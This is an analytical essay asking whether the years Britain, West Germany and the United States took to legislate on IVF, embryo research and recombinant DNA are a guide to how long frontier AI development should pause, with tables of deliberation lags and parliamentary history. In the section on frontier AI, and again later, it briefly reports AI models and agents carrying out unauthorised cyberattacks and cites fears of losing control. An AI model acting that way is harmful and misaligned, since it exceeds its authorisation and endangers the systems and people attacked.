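# Whether the time societies took to deliberate on biotechnology is a guide for advanced AI

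## What is being compared, and why it bears on a pause

When a new technology alarms people, governments usually take years to settle the law on it. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises an egg in the laboratory and places the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way was born in England in July 1978, and the British Parliament passed a statute on fertility treatment and embryo research a little over twelve years later, in November 1990. Governments face the same problem with artificial intelligence, but have much less time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown giving even "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

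These figures measure different things. Twelve years is how long one country took to get from an event to a law. Amodei wants his year or two mainly for alignment, the technical work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and he mentions time for public deliberation as a further benefit. Some people compare such figures and conclude that AI development should wait several years for democratic deliberation to catch up. Getting from the twelve years to a recommendation about AI takes several steps of argument, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

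British politicians have already made this comparison. On 26 January 2026 Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked the government for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Her model was the committee that the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report became the basis of the 1990 Act. The minister pointed instead to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI systems. Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath also cited the Warnock committee when he opened a Lords debate on an international halt to superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko supported the commission but rejected the halt as unenforceable (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so someone can favour a Warnock-style commission without wanting a pause. Lord Clement-Jones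 added that the Lords' own AI committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, to no effect (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

People also draw opposite lessons from the same history. Verity Harding, in *AI Needs You*, is encouraged that society managed to steer IVF. Her reviewer in Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* worried about how long that took, given how fast AI develops.

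### Recombinant DNA, embryo research and frontier AI

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has assembled from more than one source. In the classic method, an enzyme cuts a gene out of one organism's DNA, and the scientist splices it into a small ring of bacterial DNA that the bacterium copies each time it divides. Researchers in California first did this in the early 1970s, and it led to genetic engineering, including bacteria that make human insulin. Scientists in the field were the first to raise the alarm. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, which belongs to a species that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such a microbe could escape and spread. The scientists feared an accident that could affect everyone who lived near a laboratory.

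IVF made embryo research possible by putting human embryos where scientists could study them, and the objection to this research was moral. Warnock recalled, in an interview carried by BioEdge, that a live embryo in a laboratory had no precedent. Scientists could not decently implant an embryo after experimenting on it, since they might have damaged it. Research therefore meant creating embryos and then destroying them, which some people called murder. The dispute spread beyond fertility medicine because IVF became what Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, calls the platform for later work on cloning and stem cells. (Embryonic stem cells come from a very early embryo and can grow into any tissue of the body.) The 1990 Act was the first British regulation of fertility treatment and research, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and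 fertility research regulations*, and it allows research on an embryo only up to fourteen days. It has provided the framework for more than 35 years, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* warns that new science is now testing its limits.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given date, and the work of building their successors. Developers make these systems by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until it predicts and then acts well on enormous quantities of data. They do not write in the abilities one by one, and often find out only afterwards what a system can do. Today's frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that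 in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code is used to build the next generation of models, and the biology of the 1970s had no close parallel to this. The fears about AI are also broader than those in either biotechnology dispute, and include loss of control over the systems, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and mass unemployment.

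Before a technology is in use, a legislature can draw a line without taking much from anyone. Once it is in use, people have money and jobs that depend on it, and in the case of IVF they have children, so forbidding some part of it means taking something away. Lord Hunt's example of acting early was the fourteen-day rule, which the Warnock committee proposed when, by his account, laboratories could keep an embryo alive for only two days. He also said that the committee's work came long before science made IVF possible, but Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was already four when the government appointed the committee. The law came after the treatment but before the later embryo research.

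The Collingridge dilemma is a standard objection to legislating early. While a technology is young, nobody can tell what its effects will be, and by the time the effects are plain, changing course is hard. Amodei applies this to the AI of 2023 and 2024. He argues that a statute from those years might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He now thinks the dangers are definite enough for binding rules. A developer has an obvious interest in that account of the past, but the general point does not depend on it. Deliberation is worth more once there is something specific to deliberate about, so a year of delay early in a technology's life may achieve less than a year later on.

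### Lags, milestones and pauses

A deliberation lag is the time between a stated starting event, such as public alarm, and a stated milestone in a society's response. The milestone can be an inquiry's report, or a statute being passed or taking effect. It can also be interim rules, meaning guidelines, licensing schemes or funding conditions that bind in practice before a statute exists.

Anyone who quotes a lag has to state its start and end points, because the figure depends heavily on them. The first IVF birth came twelve years before the British statute and six years before the Warnock report, which was published two years after the committee was appointed. It would also be reasonable to start counting before the birth. *Infertility*, a chapter on Warnock's work, notes that people had been discussing regulation for at least a decade before the committee met, which would make the lag to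 the statute eighteen years or more. All four figures describe one country and one technology, so a supporter of a long pause could accurately quote eighteen years and an opponent could accurately quote two for the same case.

A pause is a halt to frontier AI development, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The open letter of 2023 asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts. A bill now before the US Congress would stop work on systems above a certain size until a federal safety review is running, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. In a slowdown, which Amodei wants, development continues at a reduced rate. He says that pacing does not mean halting, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*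 reports that he repeated in November 2026 that a halt would be neither workable nor desirable. The past halts that biologists and governments agreed or ordered are usually called moratoriums.

### Time taken, time needed and time available

Suppose a county wants to build a bypass, residents object, and the government issues its decision ten years later. The public notices, hearings, inspector's report and drafting of the order took three years. Nothing happened during the other seven, because the council ran out of money, an election intervened and the file sat in a drawer. The time needed for the decision was therefore three years, although the time taken was ten.

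Now suppose a second county plans a similar road, and its contractor will start digging in two years, so the time available is two years. An inquiry that needs three years will finish after construction has started. The contractor would have to wait one more year for the findings to count, and the ten years that the first county took do not affect that figure. In general, the pause needed for deliberation is the time needed minus the time available, and if the result is zero or less, deliberation requires no pause. A slowdown increases the time available. If the contractor agrees to prepare the site at half speed, the two years become four, and the inquiry finishes a year before digging starts.

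The time taken can be measured once someone has chosen the start and end dates, but the time needed is a judgement. A second inspector might have cut the three years to two. But some of the idle years may have been useful, because tempers cooled or because a new council that both sides trusted came in, and then three years is too low. In the IVF case, the same doubt applies to the four years before the government appointed a committee and the six years between the committee's report and the statute.

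The time available for AI has to be forecast, and forecasts differ widely. Amodei thinks present trends will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they hold for another year or two. If there are two years available and AI law takes twelve, as the British statute did, the pause would need to last ten years. No pause would be needed if the law took only two years, the time the Warnock committee took to inquire and report. But Lord Tarassenko reminded the Lords that a minority of experts, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think superintelligence is a long way off. If they are right, there may be time for a twelve-year process without a pause.

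### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for carrying biotechnology's delays over to AI runs like this:

1. Societies took a certain length of time, from about two years to more than twelve, to get from alarm over a biotechnology to settled law.
2. The political process set that length, more than the technology did.
3. AI is going through the same process.
4. So AI needs a similar length of time.
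5. Deliberation governs the outcome only if development waits for it.

If all five hold, frontier AI development should wait for roughly as long as biotechnology law took, less whatever time is available anyway.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the time taken, in its first premise, to the time needed, in its fourth. The premises in between do not justify this step unless the inquiries, consultations and lawmaking required most of the years that passed in the biotechnology cases. Testing this means checking what filled the time in each case.

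The same accounting helps test the claim that politics determined how long deliberation took. If ministers spent years waiting for a slot in the parliamentary timetable, that would support the claim. If they were waiting for scientists to find out whether a danger was real, that would weaken it, and the length might not carry over to AI, because AI research may answer its own questions faster or slower than biology did. The IVF record already gives some reason to doubt the claim. According to *Infertility*, public debate grew and an official response became more urgent as doctors treated more women. At least at the start, then, the spread of the technology was driving the timing of the political response.

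Biotechnology law passed through stages such as a formal inquiry and interim rules. One can check whether AI is now going through the same process by seeing which of these stages it has reached. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in the US Congress, but a bill falls well short of any of these stages.

Concluding that AI needs a similar length of time also assumes that delays in one field are evidence about another, which is only sometimes true. Critics of the comparison usually raise four differences: AI reaches into most of the economy, it moves faster, a handful of companies build the frontier systems, and rival states are competing over them. These differences do not all affect the time needed. A broader technology probably adds to it, because a legislature has more to settle. Speed reduces the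 time available but barely changes how long a public hearing takes. Rivalry between states mostly affects whether anyone will agree to wait.

The remaining premise is that deliberation governs a technology only if development waits. IVF looks like a counterexample, because clinics went on treating patients throughout the 1980s and Britain still got a law that has lasted for more than three decades. Defenders of the premise can reply that the law's best-known limit concerned research that laboratories could not yet do, so that research was in effect waiting. They can add that AI will not wait in the same way. Amodei observes that AI could go from an amusing toy to his "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. The more direct evidence comes from the occasions when biologists did stop work so that others could deliberate, and from whether the rules that followed were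 better as a result.

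## When delays in one field are evidence about another

To argue by analogy is to infer from some similarities between two things that they share a further feature. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they have living creatures too. The argument from biotechnology to AI has the same form. In both fields, scientists warned of dangers, developers expected large benefits, and governments had no law ready. Biotechnology law took years to settle, so, by analogy, AI law should too.

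An argument by analogy can rest on many similarities and still be weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which makes ancient Mars a better candidate for life than the frozen Mars of today, even though it was less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder to sustain. So a similarity can weaken a conclusion, and many similarities have no bearing on it.

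Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that in an argument from analogy, the features two things share must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. Here that feature is a length of time, so the relevant similarities between biotechnology and AI are the ones that made biotechnology law take as long as it did. If British ministers put off embryo legislation because it split their own party, the comparison depends on whether AI splits parties in the same way, not on whether an AI system resembles an embryo.

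Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because points attracted electricity in the laboratory and lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to points, yet his prediction was correct. But Franklin offered it as something to test, and a government cannot test an analogy before using it to set the length of a pause.

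Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes two looser conditions. First, the shared features must have a clear connection, causal or otherwise, to the result in the known case. Second, there must be no "critical disanalogy", a known difference in one of the features on which the result depended. Critics of the comparison therefore have to show that AI differs from biotechnology in something that helped to set the length of the delay. Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, since each rests on particular facts about its two cases. If he is right, deciding whether biotechnology's delays apply to AI requires a close look at how the years were spent.

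How strong the analogy must be also depends on the claim it supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that show an idea is worth taking seriously from those meant to make it probable to some degree. The biotechnology record is easily enough to show that the idea that AI law could take many years is worth taking seriously. The analogy would have to be much stronger to support a recommendation to pause for a particular number of years.

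Medical researchers meet a similar problem when they test a drug on rats to learn what it will do to people. *Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, notes that philosophers call this problem extrapolation and social scientists call it external validity. *Models and mechanisms* describes two difficulties that any account of extrapolation has to meet. The first is that rats and people differ in ways that affect the result. The second is that researchers know too little about the effect in people to be sure that the rat is a suitable model, and if they knew enough, they would hardly need to test the drug on rats.

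Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to work out the steps by which the drug acts in the rat and then compare the species at the steps where they are most likely to differ. If the drug harms rats only after the liver has turned it into a poison, researchers can check whether human liver cells in a dish do the same. For law, this means dividing a deliberation lag into steps, such as the inquiry, the consultation and the passage of a bill, and asking which of them are likely to go differently for AI. Researchers can make that comparison before AI law is finished.

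### The outside view and the reference class

There is a case for ignoring all this detail. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes a team, including Kahneman, that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in eighteen to thirty months. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that people who forecast from the details of their own plan leave out the interruptions that nobody foresees. They recommended the "outside view", which starts from how long comparable projects took.

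Anyone who estimates the time to an AI statute by adding up hearings and drafting sessions will probably guess too low, as the curriculum team first did. The outside view bases the estimate on a reference class of past cases, but every case belongs to many classes. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, dates the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to 1968, 23 years after their first use. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, date the American scientists' first public letter about recombinant DNA to 1973 and the federal guidelines to 1976, three years later. Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 in under a week. AI has something in common with each of these cases, so a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the class.

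The curriculum team had an easier choice because the other teams were doing nearly the same job. The biologists of the 1970s did not have that advantage either. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), they had no clear reference class for judging how dangerous their new organisms might be, and relied on intuition and speculation.

Even with a well-chosen reference class, the outside view predicts the total time taken, including interruptions. It is a good way to estimate when a law will pass if governments behave as they usually do, but it does not show how much of that time the deliberation needed.

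### Taken, needed or available

The pause is the time needed minus the time available, so a difference between AI and biotechnology can change its length by changing either one. A difference that changes only the time taken makes the old lag a worse forecast of when the law will arrive, but it doesn't change the pause needed. The test for each proposed difference is therefore whether it changes the time taken, the time needed or the time available, and in which direction. A difference that changes none of them is not an objection to the argument.

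A hypothetical country took eight years to pass a law on embryo research. It needed four of those years: two for an inquiry, one for public consultation, and one for Parliament. The bill waited for the other four because the governing party was divided.

Laboratories in this country are now learning to grow embryo-like structures from skin cells. The science and the experts are much the same as before, but the politics has changed because a licensing authority now exists and a minister can extend its powers after a year's consultation. Researchers expect to take three years to perfect the technique, which leaves enough time to deliberate without pausing the research.

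A company in the same country is also developing a headset that reads people's moods from their brain activity. The science has little in common with embryology, but the political situation is similar. No regulator covers the device, many people object to it on grounds of conscience, and the governing party is again divided. An inquiry, a consultation and a bill will take the same four years. The company plans to start selling the headset in three years, so finishing deliberation before sales begin requires a one-year pause.

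The embryo law is a better guide to the headset than to the embryo-like structures, because its eight years were spent on political steps. If the bill had been held up until embryologists finished an experiment, we could learn little about the headset from the delay.

If the company in the headset example hires more engineers and can sell after one year, the time available falls and the pause grows to three years, although the politics has not changed. If instead schools, employers and courts all want to use the device, the inquiry may need two more years to hear from them. The time needed then rises to six years, and with the original sales date the pause is again three years. An election that interrupts the bill adds only to the time taken.

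That last case is a practical problem because, if the party quarrels for four years again, a one-year pause will expire long before there is a law. A pause that lasts until the law is in force would avoid this, but it would run for five years. Supporters of a long pause can reasonably say that governments waste time and that a plan should allow for it. But they are then asking developers to wait through the government's delays as well as its deliberation, which is harder to defend.

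Genetic engineering provides two cases with similar science but different politics. In the 1970s a fairly small community of researchers agreed on how to keep recombinant DNA experiments safe. Since 2015 scientists have tried to agree on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit. Vermeer reports that this debate involves more people, more money and deeper ethical disagreement, and that leading scientists have split over whether to call a moratorium. Knowing how quickly the first group agreed would have been little help in predicting how the second debate would go.

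### Earlier comparisons with AI

Katja Grace studied the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, to find out whether early work on AI safety had any chance of success. She checked whether the conference shared six features that made such work look unpromising. She found the cases broadly alike in four respects: the risk at Asilomar was fairly new, it was hard to assess, the scientists could not safely learn by trial and error, and most of the precautions would have been useless if the danger was not real. The cases differed in the other two. Many leading biologists were worried, whereas few leading AI researchers were in 2015, and the biologists faced immediate risks, while the AI work concerned risks at least fifteen years off.

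Both of those differences have since shrunk. Blue and Hogan note that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, and AI agents have by now carried out real attacks on computer systems. Asilomar is therefore a closer match for AI on Grace's list than it was when she wrote. But she chose her features because they bear on whether a safety effort succeeds, and some of them have no obvious effect on how long one takes. A risk that is hard to assess probably adds to the time needed, while one that is already present leaves less time available.

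Vermeer's study, published by the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies on four characteristics:

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
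| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer includes no column for AI because he thinks the entries depend on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, lessons from nuclear technology may apply. If it poses little risk, the Internet is a better model. He concludes that perhaps no past model is wholly suitable for AI.

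Some of his entries for genetic engineering are open to dispute. He says biotechnology had no military use in the Asilomar period, but Grace found that people were already worried about biological weapons and that the conference organisers kept the subject off the agenda. He also says private companies lead both genetic engineering and AI, though publicly funded scientists led the work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Three of his four characteristics mainly concern how dangerous a technology is and whether anyone could enforce a halt. High barriers to entry may also increase the time available by keeping new competitors out.

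An analogy with serious flaws can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, a comparison that critics often reject because AI is software with uses across the economy. Hatz found that much of this work does not depend on a close likeness. Some of it borrows concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states, and some draws warnings from failure. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Bold proposals for AI are also harder to dismiss because governments once seriously discussed such a plan.

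Baroness Harding uses biotechnology in this looser way when she calls for a Warnock-style commission on superintelligence. A country can borrow the idea of a commission even if AI and embryos have almost nothing in common. But Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely similar. Copying the length of a delay requires at least as much similarity.

None of these studies measures how long deliberation took. Vermeer draws a timeline for each technology but doesn't calculate the lags, and Grace's fifteen-year threshold concerns how far ahead people saw a danger. Hatz mentions that radical plans for nuclear control were seriously considered between 1944 and 1951, but that is how long an opportunity lasted, and it produced no law.

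Blue and Hogan's criticism of Asilomar affects what the three-year American lag can show, though they do not measure durations either. About 140 people attended the 1975 conference, nearly all of them scientists, and they kept the discussion mostly to laboratory safety. In Blue and Hogan's view, this left the public to accept rules that experts had written and kept larger questions, such as what the research was for, out of the debate. They see the same pattern in AI. A 2017 conference at the same site produced a set of principles, and the organisation behind it wrote the 2023 open letter calling for a pause to give "AI labs and experts" time to write safety protocols. Their complaint that such efforts dwell on speculative future dangers is less convincing now than their complaint about who took part.

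Defenders of Asilomar think it worked because its agenda was narrow. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who helped organise it, told Grace that the method suits scientific questions and would not work for disputes about values, like the one over stem cells. If they are right, the three years from letter to guidelines indicate how long experts needed to agree on containing a laboratory hazard. A society that also wanted the public to decide whether the work should go ahead, and for whose benefit, would probably have needed longer.

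## How the years were spent in the biotechnology cases

The table gives the lags for the cases that people cite most often in this argument. It also includes a 1962 American drug law, which Congress passed unusually fast.

| Case | Start | Milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Scientists ask colleagues to halt some experiments, July 1974 | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | 1 year 11 months |
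| Recombinant DNA, United States | The same | Federal statute | Congress passed none |
| Embryo research, Britain | First IVF birth, July 1978 | Warnock report, July 1984 | 6 years |
| Embryo research, Britain | The same | Voluntary licensing, March 1985 | 6 years 8 months |
| Embryo research, Britain | The same | Statute, November 1990 | 12 years 3 months |
| Genetic engineering, West Germany | Parliament sets up an inquiry, June 1984 | Inquiry's report, January 1987 | 2 years 7 months |
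| Genetic engineering, West Germany | The same | Statute, June 1990 | 6 years |
| Embryonic stem cells, Britain | First human cell lines, November 1998 | New regulations, January 2001 | 2 years 2 months |
| Embryonic stem cells, Germany | The same | Statute, June 2002 | 3 years 7 months |
| Drug safety, United States | News reports about thalidomide, July 1962 | Statute, October 1962 | 3 months |

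The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued the American guidelines on recombinant DNA. *A Controversy On Tape* dates them to 23 June 1976, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* to July. Counting from the scientists' first letter, in 1973, adds another year. The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, and some critics at an NIH hearing objected that other laboratories could ignore them. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have covered private companies too, but passed none. The time the United States took to pass a statute therefore has no end date. A list of completed laws would omit this case and make legislatures look quicker than they are.

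The 1962 American law that made manufacturers prove a drug works before selling it took almost three years, counted from the first hearing. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and put a bill before the Senate in 1961. In July 1962 Americans read in their newspapers how close thalidomide had come to general sale in the United States. The drug, a sedative, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed the law by October, three months after the news, because the scandal won votes for a law that was already largely written.

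The stem cell rules came relatively quickly because both countries already had embryo laws. Britain only had to widen the list of purposes for which its 1990 Act allowed embryo research, which ministers could do by regulation. Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, an index to the official record of Parliament, lists debates on the regulations in the Commons on 19 December 2000 and in the Lords on 22 January 2001. Germany had banned embryo research in 1990 but had no rule on importing stem cells derived abroad, so it wrote a new statute, which took seventeen months longer.

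### Inquiry, consultation and waiting

Only two cases, the British and German statutes of 1990, have enough dated documents to divide into stages. The next table measures time in both from the appointment of an inquiry, so that readers can compare the same stages.

| Stage | Britain, 1982–1990 | West Germany, 1984–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 24 months | 31 months |
| Consultation on the inquiry's findings | 11 months | 24 months |
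| Waiting and drafting | 53 months | 8 months |
| Passage through parliament | 11 months | 9 months |
| Total | 99 months | 72 months |

The government set up the Warnock committee in July 1982, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and expert organisations, and from 695 letters and submissions from the public. Both Houses debated the committee's report in the autumn of 1984, and most speakers opposed embryo research. In December 1984 the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell introduced a Bill to ban creating or using human embryos in the laboratory except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, according to Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation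 to achieve PGD*. But the Bill had no government support, and it ran out of parliamentary time in June.

Ministers said they would bring in a Bill of their own, covering everything in the Warnock report. The Spectator (1985) predicted a long wait, because the health and social security department would spend the next session on legislation from another set of reviews. In November 1986 the health minister, Tony Newton, put the Bill off until the next Parliament (Hansard, 1986). A fortnight later he published a consultation paper and asked for comments by 30 June 1987 (Hansard, 1986). On 26 November 1987 the government published a White Paper, a formal statement of the legislation it intended. In it, the government described two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under strict controls, and promised MPs a free vote between them (Hansard, 1987).

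Another two years passed before the government introduced a Bill. When the Commons debated the White Paper in February 1988, one MP asked for a Bill in the next session and Newton declined to promise it. In December 1988 another MP moved a motion urging the government to hurry (Hansard, 1988). The Duke of Norfolk introduced a Bill in March 1989 and pointed out that the government had left the subject out of two Queen's Speeches, which announce its programme for the session (Hansard, 1989). In July 1989 a minister could still say only that the government intended to legislate during that Parliament (Hansard, 1989). The government's Bill came in the session that opened in November 1989, and it became law on 1 November 1990.

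Some of the 53 months went into drafting the Bill. Parallel Parliament's *In Vitro Fertilisation* (2018) reproduces a speech by Lord Mackay, who became Lord Chancellor in 1987 and steered the Bill through the Lords. He remembered the drafting as "quite a challenging task" because there was no precedent. The 53 months are therefore best read as the most time Britain could have wasted after it appointed the committee. They exclude the four years between the first IVF birth and that appointment. With those years included, Britain had no inquiry sitting, no consultation open and no government Bill before Parliament for 101 of the 147 months between the birth and the statute.

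The British delay ended because the government had committed itself to legislating in the Parliament elected in 1987, which could not run beyond 1992, and because backbenchers who wanted a ban kept introducing their own Bills. No scandal or court case forced the government to act.

West Germany looks quicker partly because the count starts later. Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues (1993), in *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, begin their history in 1976, when the research ministry appointed an expert committee to write safety guidelines modelled on the American ones. The guidelines took effect in 1978. The ministry then considered a statute that would also bind private laboratories, held a hearing in 1979, and dropped the idea in 1981. Counted from 1976, the German lag is fourteen years, longer than the British one.

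Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (1989), a government report from January of that year, helps explain why the subject came back. According to the report, guidelines had been enough while genetic engineering was mostly publicly funded research, because the funder could make them binding. By the late 1980s, companies were doing their own research and planning production plants. As with IVF in Britain, the spread of the technology created the need for a law.

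The German parliamentary inquiry delivered almost 200 recommendations in January 1987. For the next two years, ministries discussed them with scientists and companies, and argued with the state governments over who had the power to legislate and who would enforce the rules. This was real consultation, but some of the time was spent waiting. Papers from the Bundestag, the lower house, show that one related motion went before the agriculture committee in December 1987, the environment committee in June 1988 and the health committee in November 1988, which was perhaps a few days' work spread over eleven months. The full Bundestag did not vote on its inquiry's report until 26 October 1989 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 1992), and by then the government had already drafted a law.

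If those two German years are treated as pure waiting, the inquiry, drafting and passage through parliament took 48 months. In Britain the inquiry, consultation and passage took 46. These totals are less comparable than they look, because only the German figure includes drafting. Still, both governments did about four years of identifiable work, though they had different constitutions and different questions to settle.

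### The Kassel ruling

On 6 November 1989, after a group of citizens sued, the highest administrative court in the German state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from building a test plant for genetically engineered insulin. According to the Los Angeles Times article *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology. Before the ruling, companies had mostly been free to act without a statute. Parliament passed one about six months later, so the ruling seems to have ended the German delay.

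The court's ruling cannot have started the process that led to the statute. The government had called a statute indispensable in January 1989. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, gave its opinion on the draft on 22 September, according to *Gentechnologie* (1990), a report from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, and the court ruled six weeks later. The ruling may have hurried the last stage, in which nine Bundestag committees were considering the draft at once. Gloede and colleagues list it among the things that changed minds in industry and science, which had at first opposed a statute, but they date it to 1988, a year too early.

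Gloede and colleagues name two other causes that fit the dates better. Companies were having trouble getting permits under the existing pollution law. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that officials in Hesse gave Hoechst permission for the second stage of its project and then reversed the decision. The European Community was also preparing directives that every member state would have to turn into national law. Hasskarl (1994) gives the deadline for the directive on laboratory and factory work as 23 October 1991, sixteen months after the German statute.

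### Rules before the statute

British clinics and laboratories had voluntary rules before 1990. On 6 November 1984, six days after the hostile debate in the Lords, an official at the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds British medical research, sent her superiors a memo about voluntary licensing. She mentioned that Norman Fowler, the secretary of state responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium on embryo research and was expected to ask for urgent self-regulation. A week later the heads of the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists agreed to recommend a licensing body. Theodosiou and Johnson, who found the memo in the archives, date the resulting Voluntary Licensing Authority to March 1985, less than five months after the memo.

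The voluntary licensing authority oversaw IVF and embryo research for the five years and eight months before the 1990 Act, but it could not punish anyone. Jo Richardson, a Labour MP who had welcomed it, told the Commons that the profession had proved unable to control some of its own members (Hansard, 1988). The Act replaced it with a statutory authority and made unlicensed work a crime. Lord Mackay said that the voluntary authority, which he called a "shadow body", had tried out the structures that Warnock proposed, and that those who framed the statute took its lessons into account.

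All three countries adopted interim rules quickly but passed a statute late or never. American scientists had guidelines within two years of the 1974 letter, German scientists within about two years of the first expert committee, and British clinics had licensing within eight months of the Warnock report. The interim rules probably also lengthened the wait for a statute by making one seem less urgent. In its 1989 report, the German government called industry's voluntary commitment to the guidelines helpful for a transitional period, but objected that only a statute could give the state preventive, comprehensive and enforceable control.

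The date of the statute can therefore be a poor guide to how long a technology went ungoverned. British clinics that respected the Voluntary Licensing Authority had outside supervision in 1985, though clinics that ignored it had none until the statute took effect.

### Whether Britain needed the years it took

Britain's 101 months without formal activity are the main test of whether the time a society took shows how much time it needed. People who think most of this delay was avoidable can point to surrogacy. The Warnock committee dealt with it in the same report as embryo research, and Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies within a year, even though the same ministers faced the same crowded session. Newton later explained that the government could respond quickly because a clear consensus had emerged early.

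Ministers disagreed about embryo research. The Spectator reported that the Leader of the House, the government Chief Whip and the chairman of the Conservative Party all voted for Powell's Bill, while the health minister Kenneth Clarke voted against it and most of the Cabinet abstained. A government Bill would have forced them to choose. The 1987 solution of two clauses and a free vote let them avoid choosing, and it did not require three years of thought. Parliamentary time was short, but the wish to avoid a split explains more of the delay.

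Ministers defended the pace. In February 1988 Newton admitted that it could look like "a rather leisurely process", but he argued that slow and open progress would keep the law from going too far on matters where society was still forming its view. Another reason for consulting again after Warnock was that the quarrel over embryo research had crowded out other questions in the report, such as what children should be able to learn about a sperm or egg donor. When the Commons debated the Bill in April 1990, the minister who opened the debate said that the Bill had "benefited from the time that has elapsed" because each stage had opened up more common ground (Hansard (1990)). He made an exception for embryo research, which had caused most of the delay and on which he thought there would never be a consensus.

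The votes did change, though. In 1985 MPs supported a ban on embryo research by 238 to 66. On 23 April 1990 they rejected one by 366 to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page from The Christian Institute, which campaigned against embryo research. The vote for a ban fell by only 43 while the vote against it rose by 300, so most of the swing must have come from MPs who stayed away in 1985 or entered the Commons later, rather than from MPs who changed sides. Some of them may have had the same opinion all along.

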